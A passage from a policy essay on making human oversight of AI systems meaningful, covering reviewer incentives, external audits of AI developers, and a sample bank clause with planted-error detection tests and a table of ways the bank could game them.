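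A reviewer's intentions are the hardest condition to write into a rule. EDPS cites experiments by the European Commission's research service with 1,400 professionals who made decisions about hiring or lending. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. Training reviewers would not be enough if their employer benefited from unfair decisions.

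*The oversight paradox*, a 2026 World Economic Forum opinion article, argues that people lose the ability to check work they no longer do themselves. It recommends regular practice without the AI system, and rules that require reviewers to show they can override it. That is better than requiring a reviewer to be present, but a reviewer could still meet the requirement just by knowing how to operate the override. The test also needs to establish whether they recognise when an override is needed.

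EDPS accepts much of Green's argument. It says oversight cannot repair an inherently flawed system, and it supports public evaluation and approval before deployment as an additional safeguard. It would reject some uses outright, such as emotion recognition in recruitment. But it sees a role for human oversight alongside these measures, and calls for standard ways to measure whether overseers detect and correct errors.

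This seems a reasonable answer to Green where a system is useful but sometimes wrong. It works only if an organisation can officially find that oversight has failed, and if that finding has consequences for the system as well as for the reviewers. An organisation that tests its reviewers but keeps using the software whatever the result is another example of the problem Green describes.

Johann Laux, a legal scholar whose proposals EDPS discusses, starts from distrust of the overseers. He recommends rotating them, involving several people, letting courts hear challenges, and testing how well oversight works and publishing the results. Publication would help outsiders judge whether a reviewer is merely symbolic. It would also turn the test result into a target, so the people who publish it should not control the test.

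### External audits of AI developers

Outsiders who check the companies developing the most advanced AI systems face the same choice of evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

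The value of such an audit depends on what the auditor tests. An auditor can confirm that a control exists by reading the company's policy, and that staff use it by looking for the required approvals in a sample of records. A company whose reviewers approve everything unread could pass both tests. Only a test with known faults, such as the staged sabotage that Chan and colleagues propose, would show how often the control catches one.

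The Gujarat experiment suggests that a company should not choose its auditor or pay it directly. A public body could instead assign auditors from an approved list and collect the fees.

Embedded evaluators have an advantage over visiting auditors because a company cannot easily prepare for someone who is always there. But they may come to see problems as their hosts do, and they need the company's cooperation to see anything. They may also be pressured, as the Boeing delegate was over a 737 MAX. Their position would be stronger if the company could not end their contract early and an outside body automatically received their findings.

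A requirement to audit whether staff detect planted faults would need to specify in advance who selects the auditor, who decides when and where to plant the faults, and what the company must stop doing if its staff miss too many. A company that decides this consequence itself can accept a bad result without changing anything.

### A sample clause

The following clause is for the bank whose staff review software-drafted replies to complaints. It assumes ten reviewers who can each check 45 replies a day, spending eight minutes on each reply. The figures are illustrative, and a bank would have to set its own based on how much harm a wrong reply can do.

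1. **Authority.** The bank shall send no software-drafted reply until a named reviewer has approved it. Reviewers may change or stop any reply without a manager's consent. The bank shall set no target for the number or share of approvals.
2. **Time.** The bank shall provide at least eight minutes of reviewing time per reply, on average, and shall assign no reviewer more than 45 replies a day. If more replies arrive, it shall add trained reviewers or hold the replies.
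3. **Access to evidence.** Reviewers shall see the complaint, the customer's records and the rules that apply. For one reply in 20, chosen at random, they shall record the right outcome before the software's draft appears.
4. **Detection test.** An independent tester shall place at least 200 planted errors in the queue each quarter, at unpredictable times, and ensure that none reaches a customer. The team shall catch at least 70 per cent of them and reject no more than 5 per cent of sound replies. The tester, not the bank, shall choose the errors.
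5. **Response to failure.** If the team fails the test, or the test does not take place, the bank shall halve each reviewer's daily limit within five working days. It shall have an outsider recheck 200 randomly chosen replies approved that quarter, and shall correct any harm found. It shall not report that quarter's replies as reviewed. It shall examine workload, tools and training before considering discipline against any reviewer. After two failures in a row, it shall stop using the software for live replies until the team has passed a test on replies that do not go to customers.

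With 200 planted errors, chance affects the result only modestly. A team that truly catches 75 per cent of such errors would fail by bad luck in about one of every 23 quarters, while a team that catches 60 per cent would pass less than 1 per cent of the time. The planted errors would make up less than 1 per cent of a quarter's replies and take about 27 hours to review.

The fifth part responds to both Green and Elish. It allows the software to be withdrawn after a failed test, and it requires the bank to examine the reviewers' working conditions before blaming them for a low score. A bank that cares about its published coverage would also lose something it values if nobody was catching errors.

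### How the bank could still game it

| Part | Possible gaming | A partial safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | Managers let it be known that stopping replies harms a career | Ask former reviewers, and follow what happened to people who stopped many replies |
| Time | Reviewers get eight minutes on the rota but must answer the phone as well | Compare the rota with call logs and other work records |
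| Access to evidence | Reviewers open files unread, or guess an outcome before the draft appears | Check some of the first decisions against an expert's |
| Detection test | Someone leaks the planted errors, or the bank presses for easier ones | Change testers, and include real errors that escaped earlier reviews |
| Response to failure | The bank disputes the test until the quarter is over | Apply the limits while the dispute continues |

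Staff might also work carefully while they expect a test and relax afterwards. Spreading the planted errors across the quarter makes this harder. The recheck of approved replies can reveal it, but that recheck happens only after a failed test. An occasional recheck after a successful quarter would be worth the extra 27 hours, because otherwise nobody would look for real defects when the test score was good.

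The clause also covers only replies the bank classifies as software-drafted. An employee could paste the software's text into a blank letter and send it as their own, or the bank could move simple complaints to a category of "service messages". Neither would affect the test score, since those letters would never enter the queue. To catch this, the outside tester could compare the number of letters customers received about complaints with the number in the review log, and read a sample of those missing from the log.

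The 70 per cent threshold is another weakness. The bank and the tester may gradually settle on planted errors that a typical team can just about catch, especially if a failure would be expensive for both. A regulator that wrote the same threshold into a general rule would encourage this across an industry, because organisations with easy tests would look as safe as those with good reviewers. The regulator could instead require each organisation to disclose examples of its retired test errors along with its score, so outsiders can judge how hard the test was.
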